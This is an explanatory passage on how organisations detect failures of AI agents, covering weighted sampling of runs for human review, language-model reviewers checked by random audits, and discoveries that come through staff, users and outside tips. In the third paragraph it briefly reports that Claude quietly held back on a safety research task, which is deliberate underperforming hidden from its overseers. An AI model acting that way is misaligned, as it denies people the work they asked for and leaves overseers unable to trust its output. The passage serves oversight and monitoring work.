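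Reviewers can use their time better by reading a larger share of the risky runs, as long as every run has some chance of selection. Suppose they read 10% of the runs with internet access and 0.5% of the rest. Each failure they find then stands for 10 failures in the first group or 200 in the second. If they found three failures in the first group and one in the second, they would estimate 230 in total, but this figure would be rough because most of it comes from a single case. If they never reviewed the second group, they would estimate 30 and could not tell how many failures they had missed there.

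A language model can do most of the reading if people check a random sample of its work, including runs it labelled harmless. Li and colleagues tested a version of this, using a language model's verdicts in place of an expert's. The method cut the number of these trusted verdicts from about 3,000 to 900, but needed almost 9,000 sessions instead of 3,000 to reach the same conclusion. That tradeoff is worthwhile if runs are easy to collect and expert reviewers are scarce.

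Chance discoveries by staff are also useful. In one case Zvi describes, Claude held back on a safety research task without saying so, and Anthropic found out three days later when somebody read the research notebook.

Reports from users and outsiders can reveal failures in activity that nobody logged. In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip about contractors who had obtained a key to its models and were using it for unassigned work. The key had worked for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all the delay came before the tip.

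Every case record should therefore say how the failure was discovered. A congressional letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar says that the earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. If outsiders or chance accounted for 15 of a team's last 20 discoveries, its monitors are missing a great deal, however well they detect planted failures. People harmed by an agent may not be customers of the company that runs it, so the company also needs a public address for reports and someone who reads them every day.
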